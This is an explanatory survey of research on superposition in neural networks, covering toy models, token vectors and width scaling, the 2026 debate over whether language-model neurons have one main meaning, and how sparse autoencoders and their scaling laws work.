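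But features that always occur together can also merge. If the network stores only the sum of A and B and outputs half of it for each, the loss is p/12, which is lower than the loss from dropping one unless p is 1. Elhage and colleagues saw both effects in training. Features that never occurred together usually ended up in opposite directions. Features that always occurred together got perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring ones if there wasn't.

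With three such pairs in two dimensions, the network stored all six features as a hexagon when they were active on less than about 5% of inputs. As the features became more frequent, one pair after another merged into a single direction, and by about 25% all three pairs had merged. Counting directions in the merged network would give three, although the data contained six features.

Correlations between features can also reduce interference where it would do the most harm. A network of width 10 learned two sets of ten features, where the features within a set always occurred together. It gave the features within each set nearly perpendicular directions, so almost all the overlap was between the sets. On inputs that involve only one set, such a network behaves almost as if it had no superposition.

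In these experiments the network tolerates overlap despite the interference it causes, but *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* argues that overlap can also be useful. If two features often occur together, like "Christmas" and "December", an overlap between their directions shifts the reading of each towards its correct value, and the network doesn't need to filter it out. This works best when a few common patterns account for most of the variation in the features. Weight decay, a training method that shrinks weights towards zero, also favours this solution, because filtering out interference requires larger weights. The network needs a direction of length about 1 for each feature to do that, so the total size of its weights grows with the number of features.

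*Spectral Superposition* (2026) makes a related distinction between incidental interference, which occurs when there are too many features for each to have its own dimension, and structural interference, which reflects a relationship between the features. In its example, the features of a hand game overlap with one another, and so do those of a coin, but the two sets do not interfere with each other. An analysis that treats every feature as an independent direction would miss this structure.

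There is some evidence that overlaps due to correlation are also more reproducible. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten networks in each condition, with three times as many classes as dimensions, and compared the angles between the same pairs of classes in different networks. The correlation of these angles between networks was only about 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, but between 0.80 and 0.92 when all the inputs were correlated. So an overlap between two unrelated features is probably an accident of one training run, and a probe that confuses them in one model may not confuse them in another.

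### Networks said to compute in superposition

A language model has to compute with features as well as store and reconstruct them. Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks that computed the absolute values of features in superposition. Braun and colleagues' network, which had 50 neurons for 100 features, was a more ambitious test, but its advantage came from target outputs that mixed in the inputs.

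According to *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, this advantage grew with the size of the mixture. The directions the neurons learned also lay mostly in a 50-dimensional space determined by the mixture, so the network was apparently using its 50 neurons to fit the mixture.

This seems to show that that network is not an example of computation in superposition, but it leaves the general question open, because the later network trained on the fourth power of the error had no such mixture in its task. The dispute also shows that a low error is not enough evidence of computation in superposition, even when a network has more functions to compute than neurons. Researchers also have to rule out simpler ways of getting the same error.

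### A prediction about width and error

A toy model is more informative about language models if researchers can test its predictions on them. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, derived a prediction about how fast a model's error falls as its width grows. Researchers already knew that a language model's error falls roughly as a power of its size. Liu and colleagues proposed superposition as a cause.

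They used almost the same network as Elhage and colleagues, with 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100. All features were equally important, but some were more frequent than others. The frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α made the frequencies more unequal. On average, one feature was active per input.

Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition by changing the weight decay. Positive weight decay shrinks every feature direction a little at each training step, while negative weight decay pushes the length of every direction towards 1. After training, most lengths were close to either 0 or 1, so they could count a feature as represented if its length was above one half. With strong weight decay, the network represented about as many features as it had dimensions, which they call weak superposition. They use the term strong superposition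 for what happened with small or negative weight decay, when the network represented nearly all 1,000 features.

The error has a different source in each regime. Under weak superposition, it comes from the dropped features and is proportional to their combined frequency, so how it falls with width d depends on the frequencies. For α above 1, the error is proportional to 1/d^(α−1) in the ideal case, and for α equal to 1, it falls only slowly.

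Under strong superposition, the network drops almost no features, and the error comes from interference between them. The squared overlap between two feature directions averages about 1/d, where d is the network's width, as it does for random directions, so doubling the width halves the error. In larger networks with 10,240 features, Liu and colleagues fitted an error proportional to 1/d^a and found a between 0.89 and 1.01 for three very different distributions of feature frequency. When the frequencies are very unequal, the error falls faster than this.

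The error was also much lower under strong superposition in these larger networks, which is a reason to expect training to move towards it. But Liu and colleagues chose the regime by setting the weight decay. Their experiments therefore show what follows from strong superposition, and they had to examine language models to find out whether it occurs in them.

### Token vectors in language models

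The output layer of a language model has a vector of d numbers for every token in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of each vector with its final activation vector and converts the results into probabilities. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its vector as the feature's direction.

These vectors have to overlap, because a typical vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens and the models are at most several thousand dimensions wide. By the argument behind the Welch bound, the average squared overlap for 50,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 is at least 0.00022, no matter what the model has learned.

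Liu and colleagues examined the output layers of four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. No token had a vector of length zero. The average squared overlap between token vectors roughly followed 1/d, but the data were so noisy that Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them. They concluded that language models are in strong superposition.

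These two measurements are weak evidence about what training does, because an untrained output layer filled with random numbers would also have nonzero vectors whose squared overlaps average 1/d. The measurements do suggest that training has not crowded the token vectors into a small part of the space.

The errors of the models are more informative. Liu and colleagues tested the models on four collections of text and fitted the formula

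error = C/d^a + a constant

with the same C and a for all the models. The constant could differ for each pairing of a model family with a text collection. It stands for error that greater width would not remove, such as the unpredictability of the text itself. The best fit was a = 0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04.

They got a similar value for the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study the effects of scale. In these models, the error is inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.35, and the number of parameters grows as the width to the power 2.52. Multiplying the two exponents gives 0.88, with an uncertainty of 0.06.

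Both values are close to the prediction of 1 for strong superposition and hard to reconcile with weak superposition. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1. If a model of width d represented only the d most frequent of 50,000 tokens, doubling d from 1,000 to 2,000 would reduce the width-dependent error by about 18%. Strong superposition predicts a reduction of 50%, and the fitted exponent of 0.91 gives 47%. Weak superposition of tokens was not very plausible to begin with, though, because language models can produce rare words.

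It is less clear that superposition causes the pattern. The wider models in each family are generally deeper too and have more parameters, so the fit cannot separate the effect of width from the effects of depth and parameter count. Liu and colleagues recognise this and suggest that a well-designed model balances width against depth, so the errors from both should fall at similar rates. This is reasonable, but they did not test it.

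Other theories also predict an error proportional to 1/d. In one that Liu and colleagues discuss, many parts of a network do the same task with independent noise, and averaging over more parts reduces the error. They think this applies mainly to networks with excess capacity, which may not include language models. A stricter test would use a model as wide as its vocabulary. If tokens are the features that matter, the error due to limited width should then disappear, but the models Liu and colleagues studied are much too narrow to test this.

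Guo and colleagues also cite Sarkar and Deka (2026), who trained narrow models to imitate a larger language model. In models below a critical width, the error stopped falling at a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to dropped features. The critical width followed the same k·log(m/k) rule as in the toy model. This experiment comes closer to testing features than the token measurements do, but Sarkar and Deka still infer the features from errors.

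### Why tokens are not features

Even if token vectors are in superposition, we can infer little about the number of features from the number of tokens. Developers fix a model's vocabulary before training, so we know the number of tokens without looking inside the model. Liu and colleagues themselves call the step from tokens to features a naive mapping.

A token's vector can be a combination of several features, as the "king" and "queen" example suggests. Suppose a model had 4,096 features in mutually perpendicular directions, and each token's vector combined all of them at equal strength, with its own random pattern of plus and minus signs. The model could then have 50,000 different token vectors with an average squared overlap of about 1/4,096, as strong superposition of tokens predicts, even though its features would not be in superposition.

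The number of features could also be far larger than the vocabulary. For example, a model might represent the property "this sentence is part of a French recipe", but no single token stands for it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary size may be a lower bound on the number of independent things in language. Even if that is true of language, the example with 4,096 features shows that a model doesn't need a separate feature for each token.

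The output layer's task is also easier in one respect than reading several features from the same vector. The layer can give the right token the highest score using very few dimensions. Even in two dimensions, each of 50,000 token vectors with equal lengths and different directions can get the highest score, because an activation vector has its largest dot product with the token vector that points the same way. Giving the right probabilities to many plausible tokens takes more dimensions, but that is still a different task from reading 100 active features at once.

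Belief-like features show the difference between tokens and features particularly clearly. The vocabulary contains tokens for "true" and "false", but the vector for "true" helps the model predict when that word comes next, which is different from representing whether the speaker believes the sentence. Evidence about such features has to come from activations inside the model.

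## What individual neurons in language models respond to

Researchers who look for features inside a model often start with its neurons, because they can study a neuron without first choosing a direction in activation space. Many neurons seemed to have no clear meaning, and until recently many researchers attributed this to superposition. In late 2026, researchers at the AI start-up Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme presented evidence that most neurons in language models have one main role. If they are right, the case for superposition among neurons is weaker than it seemed. But the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so it could still represent more features than it has dimensions.

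### The evidence up to 2023

The best-known polysemantic neuron comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues described this neuron, 4e:55, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also described a circuit, or group of connected neurons, in which a car neuron in one layer fed into several dog neurons in the next. They inferred that the network was storing "car" in neurons that mainly responded to other things, so that a later layer could recover it from the combination.

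In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) used sparse probes to look for features in language models. A sparse probe detects a feature using only a few neurons. If a probe with a single neuron does about as well as one with many, the model probably has a neuron for that feature. They found such neurons in the middle layers, including one for French text. In early layers, no single neuron picked out certain features, such as the phrase "social security". Several neurons together identified the phrase, though each also responded to unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues took this as a sign of superposition. As with rotated features, however, it shows only that the feature doesn't line up with one neuron, and the layer could still have fewer features than neurons.

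In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published the same year, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tried to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. They showed GPT-4 some texts together with a neuron's activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and Bills and colleagues compared the predictions with the real activations. The explanation captured more than half of the variance in activations for only 5,203 of the model's 307,200 neurons, or 1.7%.

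A neuron may score low on this test because it responds to unrelated things, because GPT-4 wrote a bad explanation of a simple neuron, or because GPT-4 made bad predictions from a good explanation. The result therefore doesn't rule out that most neurons have a clear role that the method failed to find.

### Cammarata's reinterpretation

Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, was an author of both *Zoom In* and the OpenAI paper. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), he argues that he and his colleagues misread the main examples of superposition. He calls this a working hypothesis.

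When Cammarata looked again at the images that activate neuron 4e:55, he noticed that they share a V shape, which appears in the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. He found more than a hundred neurons in the same network that respond to a pose or shape shared by several kinds of object.

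The neuron's response to a pool table is important evidence for the "V shape" description, because nobody who thought of 4e:55 as a neuron for cats and cars would have expected it. Fitting cats and cars isn't enough, since an imaginative person can find something in common between almost any two things. The new description may still be incomplete. HeadTopics reports that, in a revision of 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the common feature. If it responds more strongly to a cat's face than to an equally pointed object of another kind, its activation contains some information about cats as well as the shape.

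Cammarata also rejects the original reading of the circuit with the car and dog neurons. If the network had stored "car" in the dog neurons for later use, some later neuron would have to read that combination, and he reports that none does. He also knows of no second published circuit of this kind. His account removes a well-known example of superposition, but it is weaker evidence that superposition is absent elsewhere, since researchers have traced relatively few circuits and Elhage and colleagues' small networks do learn superposition under the right conditions.

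Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, an image classifier. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original model's last layer. He changed the architecture using methods that later researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, but kept the model size and training data the same. He now judges 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If the layer had been hard to understand because it had too few neurons for its features, retraining it with the same number shouldn't have helped. The main weakness is that the result depends on what Cammarata counts as interpretable. Language models may also have many more features to represent than an image classifier does.

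He trained versions of the new network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions, he found neurons with broader meanings but none that mixed unrelated ones. For example, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for specific cars. This resembles the toy networks in which features that always occurred together merged into one direction. A good decoder could distinguish "van" from "sports car" in the small network's activations if the network stored both in superposition, but not if it has only a general car feature. In that case, counting every property for which a larger network has a neuron would overstate the number of features in the smaller one.

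#### How a neuron acquires several meanings

Many neurons in language models respond to more than one thing, and Cammarata explains most of these cases by what he calls recursive generalization. As training continues, a neuron gains related meanings in addition to its first. One neuron initially responded to the letters "iy", later to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think the network had combined a piece of spelling and a phrase at random.

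Under superposition, features that rarely occur together can share neurons with little interference, even if they have nothing else in common, whereas under recursive generalization, features share a neuron because they are related. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher can check whether each new meaning is closer to the neuron's existing meanings than one would expect by chance. A few striking histories like that of "do it yourself" aren't enough, because people can often construct a chain of associations afterwards, even between unrelated meanings.

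Some apparent mixtures also result from the researcher's tools. In one language model, Cammarata found a neuron that mostly responded to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found words with "pr" in them. Another neuron responded to texts about the Titanic and, apparently, to unrelated ones. Often it was responding because "boat" was about to come next. His tool didn't show this, since it covered only the preceding text.

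A neuron in Qwen3-32B, a recent open language model, can have strong positive and strong negative activations, and these two ends are called its poles. In an audit he describes as preliminary, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* also reports a new result for GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. Cammarata now thinks that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning.

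### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

Two figures for the share of neurons researchers can understand, 1.7% and, three years later, 90%, are not directly comparable, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*. They differ in the model studied, in what was counted and in the standard for counting a neuron as understandable.

| Share | Model | What it is a share of | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
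| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's predictions from a short explanation capture over half of the variance |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | The neuron has one main meaning |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles in a preliminary audit | The pole has one main job, possibly with related offshoots |

The 1.7% and 70% figures are both for the same model, GPT-2 XL. Chance can't explain the difference, because the sampling error for a random sample of 500 is only about four percentage points either way. But we can't tell how much of the difference comes from better tools and how much from the new standard.

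A hypothetical neuron shows how much the standard matters. Suppose its activation is 10 on the one token in a thousand that concerns the Titanic, 1 on another 20% of tokens, which concern ships, engines and various other things, and 0 on the rest. All its strong activations are on tokens about the Titanic, so the neuron responds mainly to one thing. But an explanation that mentions only the Titanic accounts for just 37% of the variance, because the weak activations are so much more common, and the neuron would fail the 2023 test. If the weak activations occurred on 10% of tokens instead of 20%, the same explanation would account for 52% and the neuron would pass.

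Counting poles rather than whole neurons also affects the result. If 90% of poles have one main job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles have one main job in only 81% of neurons. Even in those neurons, the two jobs can be unrelated. A neuron with strong positive activations on French recipes and strong negative ones on tax law would count as two poles with one job each, but many people would call it polysemantic.

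In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, calls the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. He thinks that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. This objection seems weaker for the "V shape" neuron, where all the relevant images share that property, than for the neuron that responds to "Iy" and "do it yourself". Those two share a history in training, but no single property covers both, so one could reasonably count them as two features in one neuron.

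Cammarata accepts that his percentages depend on where one draws these lines, and says he included a number mainly because early readers wanted one. He cares more about why things share a neuron. That priority is reasonable for understanding a network, since related meanings are easier to work with than random ones. It is less helpful for counting features, because a neuron with three related meanings could count as one feature or three.

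### What neurons contribute

Whether weak activations can be ignored depends on how much the model uses them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. Most activations therefore have little effect on the output, which partly justifies judging neurons mainly by their strong ones. But an average can hide a large effect on a few inputs, and rare features may matter only on those inputs.

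Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons cause a neuron to activate on different inputs and which later neurons use its output. They grouped similar patterns and called each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal effect than the others. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. They claim that the number of modes is small, which is a weaker claim than one meaning per neuron.

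They then had AI agents write descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. If half of the test passages activated the neuron, a description that covered only one of two equally common meanings would score at most 75%, assuming the model labelled passages that didn't fit the description as random text. So the descriptions probably cover most of what activates these neurons. However, random text is an easy comparison, since a description such as "ships" would do well even if the neuron responded only to the Titanic. A high score also doesn't show that a neuron has one meaning, because a description can list several.

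A stricter test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Tigges and colleagues replaced the real values with the simulated ones and reversed 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron, counting only damage that this method could repair. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture much of the neuron's effect on the model, though they still miss a good part of it. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check on his essay.

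#### The same contribution for different reasons

As part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). They explain in *Part 2* that a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. If this vector mixed two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both whenever it was active, even if only one fitted the text.

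They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This is evidence from outside Goodfire against the idea that neurons are mostly arbitrary mixtures. But the method can only find concepts that stand out in a neuron's effect. If the model spreads a feature over hundreds of neurons, each neuron's contribution may be too small to notice.

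One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely, both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron combines computer security and the Bible if it is judged by what activates it, but it has one simple role if it is judged by its effect on the output. An earlier automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention "John".

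The neuron also shows that a shared word can easily mislead someone measuring superposition. If a researcher measures how much the features for finance and rivers overlap using texts that all contain the word "bank", some of the same neurons will respond to both topics because of that word. The researcher might then report this as overlap between the finance and river features. To avoid this mistake, the researcher would also need texts about finance and rivers that share no important words.

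#### How many neurons a task needs

Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. If neurons were arbitrary mixtures of features, we would expect to need many more, because the irrelevant parts of each neuron would have to cancel out. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. The researchers found small sets of neurons for single steps, such as going from the city to the state, and changed the model's answer by changing those neurons.

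They also compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary and rebuild a model's activations from a few of its entries. Explanations in terms of neurons needed no more parts than explanations in terms of these entries. This undermines one practical reason for not using neurons as the units of explanation. It doesn't show how many meanings each neuron has, because the neurons in a small circuit may also do other things on other inputs.

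For some purposes, single neurons still work less well than directions that combine many of them. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, but these usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is probably because some of the information about whether a text is harmful lies outside the neurons they selected.

### Labelling neurons and understanding the model

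Even a correct label for every neuron might not fully explain the model. Nanda worries that researchers could understand some of what each neuron does and still miss something important. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and we can't tell from labels for its 307,200 neurons which pairs matter.

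A defender of the neuron approach could reply that a combination affects the output only if later parts of the model respond to it. If a single later neuron responds specifically to pointed objects together with socks, researchers will find the combination when they label that neuron. But in Hänni and colleagues' theoretical designs, a layer computes each combination across many neurons, so no label for a single neuron would reveal it. Researchers therefore need to find out whether real models use such designs, but the evidence so far comes mostly from neurons they looked at one by one.

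Others are more sceptical. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal computation. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because someone can know what a neuron usually responds to but understand very little about how the model uses it to reach an answer. Potts's criticism is fair to some of the essay, particularly its more speculative hopes for the field, but it seems too harsh on the retraining results, which other researchers can try to reproduce.

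### More neurons than dimensions

Even if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main meaning, a model could have many more features than its residual stream has dimensions. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each and a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, which makes 192 neurons per dimension. If 70% of the neurons have one main meaning, and all of these meanings are different, there are about 215,000 meanings, or 134 per dimension. This is an inference from layer sizes, not a measurement of the residual stream.

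Cammarata's view is compatible with superposition in the residual stream. He uses "superposition" to mean that a network packs unrelated things into the same neurons because they rarely occur together. A layer of 6,400 neurons with one feature each has no superposition in this sense. But the layer adds its output to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, where 6,400 vectors can't all be perpendicular. If the residual stream represents each of the 6,400 features separately, they are in superposition there.

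Each neuron in a language model may not represent a separate feature, because neurons can duplicate one another. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This suggests at least some redundancy. Neurons with different meanings can also make the same contribution. For instance, a model might have one neuron for Tuesday and another for Wednesday that both add "weekday" to the residual stream, so later layers would receive one feature from two neurons.

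Avoiding superposition would take much more redundancy among neurons across the whole model than within a single layer. The outputs of one layer in GPT-2 XL would fit into perpendicular directions if every four neurons, on average, contributed the same feature, which is plausible. For all 48 layers together, it would take 192 neurons per feature, which is much less plausible. However, the residual stream doesn't have to keep everything until the end, since later layers can remove what earlier ones added.

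The size of the residual stream is another reason not to treat GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons as that many separate features of the stream. Its 1,600 numbers can't determine the independent strengths of more than 1,600 neurons, or about 0.5% of the total, even if a decoder is given the exact set of active neurons. If the share of important activations in GPT-2 XL were similar to the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues left switched on in their much newer model, about 24,000 neurons would matter on a typical run. Later layers would then have to work with a smaller number of combined features, or with features that the model removes soon after using them.

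Within one layer, the same 7.8% would leave about 500 neurons active. With random output vectors and equal strengths, the typical interference would be √(500/1,600), or 0.56, which is too large for a dot product to measure each neuron's contribution reliably. So if thousands of neuron meanings stay separate in a model's residual stream, probably either far fewer of them are strongly active at once or their directions overlap much less than random ones would.

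A language model can have more features than neurons. A neuron can have several related meanings, or one meaning when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, and attention layers add features of their own. A direction that combines many neurons can also represent something that no single neuron does. To get a better estimate, researchers could group all the neurons in one layer by what they contribute, change each group separately, and count how many distinct responses this produces in the next layer.

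## What sparse autoencoders find as their dictionaries grow

When features don't line up with single neurons, researchers often look for their directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Between 2023 and 2024, Anthropic's largest published dictionary grew from 131,072 entries to 34 million. Many entries have a recognisable meaning and influence the model's output in line with that meaning. But even the largest dictionary lacked entries for concepts that the model could clearly answer questions about.

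### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each entry of the dictionary is a latent, and the researcher decides how many there are. The encoder computes how active each latent is, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions in proportion to their activations:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

h′ = Dz + c

Here h is the model's activation vector, z is the list of latent activations and h′ is the reconstruction. The matrix E has one row per latent, which detects it, and D has one column per latent, which is its direction. The vectors b and c are constants. Training adjusts all of these on a large collection of activation vectors to minimise

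L = |h − h′|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the latent activations. The researcher chooses λ. This version assumes every direction has length 1. The researcher doesn't supply a list of features or any labels.

The penalty is necessary because different combinations of latents can produce the same vector. In the pentagon example, feature A at strength 1 gives the same activation vector as B and E at strength 1.62 each. Neither combination has any reconstruction error, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 3.24 in the second, so the penalty makes training favour A alone.

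Suppose an SAE has learned the five pentagon directions and the activation vector contains only A, at strength 1. The encoder can remove the interference as before, here by multiplying the dot products by 1.45, subtracting 0.45 and applying the ReLU. This gives latent A an activation of 1 and the others 0, so the decoder returns A's direction, which is the original vector.

The L1 penalty also makes activations too small. If only latent A is active, with activation z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, training pushes the activation towards 0.9 instead of the correct value of 1. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoid this shrinkage by replacing the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the encoder keeps the dot product of 1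 for A and the vector is reconstructed exactly.

An SAE's encoder is fairly weak at recovering superposed features, because it computes each latent with one dot product and a simple nonlinearity. Compressed sensing could recover feature strengths more accurately. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, preferred SAEs partly because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access. An MLP layer processes its input in much the same way as an SAE's encoder. SAEs are also easier to train on very large datasets.

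During training, some latents stop activating. Templeton and colleagues count a latent as dead if it never activates over 10 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues reset dead latents to match activation vectors that the SAE reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues start each latent with the same direction in the encoder and decoder, and add a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. In their tests, up to 90% of latents died without such measures.

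### From thousands of latents to millions

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model whose MLP has 512 neurons. They had first tried to prevent superposition by training models in which very few neurons are active at once, but the neurons still had several meanings. They explain why with an example in which a model predicts better when its neuron has two meanings. The neuron can only be on or off, and there are four equally common features, only one of which is present at a time. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron is on only for the first feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of 0.82. If the neuron is on for the first two features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the average loss is only 0.69.

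"Towards Monosemanticity" trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from an ordinary language model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. It examined one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail, looking at which texts activate each latent and which next tokens the latent makes more likely. The paper argues that the typical latent is interpretable, whereas one of the model's neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

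Templeton and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large model by using three of them on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

To judge interpretability, they had Claude 3 Opus explain 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then predict new activations from its explanations. The predictions were significantly better for the latents. This doesn't settle whether neurons have one main meaning, because Cammarata's standard is looser than accurate prediction. For 82% of the latents they sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so most of these latents weren't copies of single neurons.

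Opus also graded about 1,000 activating texts for each of four latents with simple meanings. The strong activations fitted the descriptions well, and the weak ones less so. Whether a latent is active on every text about its concept is harder to check. In one such check, the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge had the highest average activation of all latents on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

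Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens, taken from the residual stream five sixths of the way through the model. Their methods kept far more of the latents alive.

| Model | Dictionary size | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
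| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's real activation vectors with an SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on another common measure, but that measure is much less informative. It compares the reconstructions with setting all the activations to zero, which damages the model so badly that even poor reconstructions score high.

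Gao and colleagues found that most latents in GPT-2 small, a much smaller model than GPT-4, seemed to have a clear meaning, but many random activations of the GPT-4 latents didn't fit one clear meaning. This problem can go undetected in automatic scoring if an explanation gains credit for covering a latent's activations but loses little for being too broad. In one example, the explanation "stop" scored well although the latent activated only at the end of phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop".

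### What has replaced these dictionaries

Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and their weights are not public. Much of the later work uses open models and trains many smaller dictionaries, often one for every layer. Gemma Scope did this for Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did the same for two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and part of a third.

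The dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B come in two sizes, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with separate ones for the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at each of 28 layers. The larger dictionaries contain about 5.5 million latents in total for each level of sparsity. This total is not a count of distinct features, because the residual stream carries information from layer to layer and the same feature can appear in many dictionaries. On attention outputs, the larger dictionaries restored the model's performance less reliably than the smaller ones.

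Newer sparsity rules have largely replaced the L1 penalty. He et al. use JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero, and leaves higher values unchanged. This avoids shrinkage and lets the number of active latents vary by token. BatchTopK also allows this variation because it fixes only the average number.

Another recent change is to reuse one dictionary for several models. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a dictionary with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. To add a model, researchers train only its encoder, decoder and constants. They keep the existing latents and their descriptions, so they don't have to describe a new set for every model.

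### What the scaling laws predict

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for how the reconstruction error on GPT-4 depends on the dictionary size m and the number of active latents k. The error is a share of the variance, so 0.3 means that the SAE leaves 30% unexplained:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k · ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With 32 active latents, this comes to

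error = 1.49/m^0.163 + 0.20

The first term shrinks by about 11% with each doubling of the dictionary. The second doesn't depend on the dictionary size, so the total can't fall below it.

| Dictionary size | Error that a larger dictionary would reduce | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 trillion | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

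The last two rows extrapolate far beyond any dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained. The fit excludes even their dictionary with 16 million latents, because they didn't have enough compute to train it until the error stopped falling. They were surprised to find a floor in the error and suggest that the activations may contain noise or some structure other than sparse directions.

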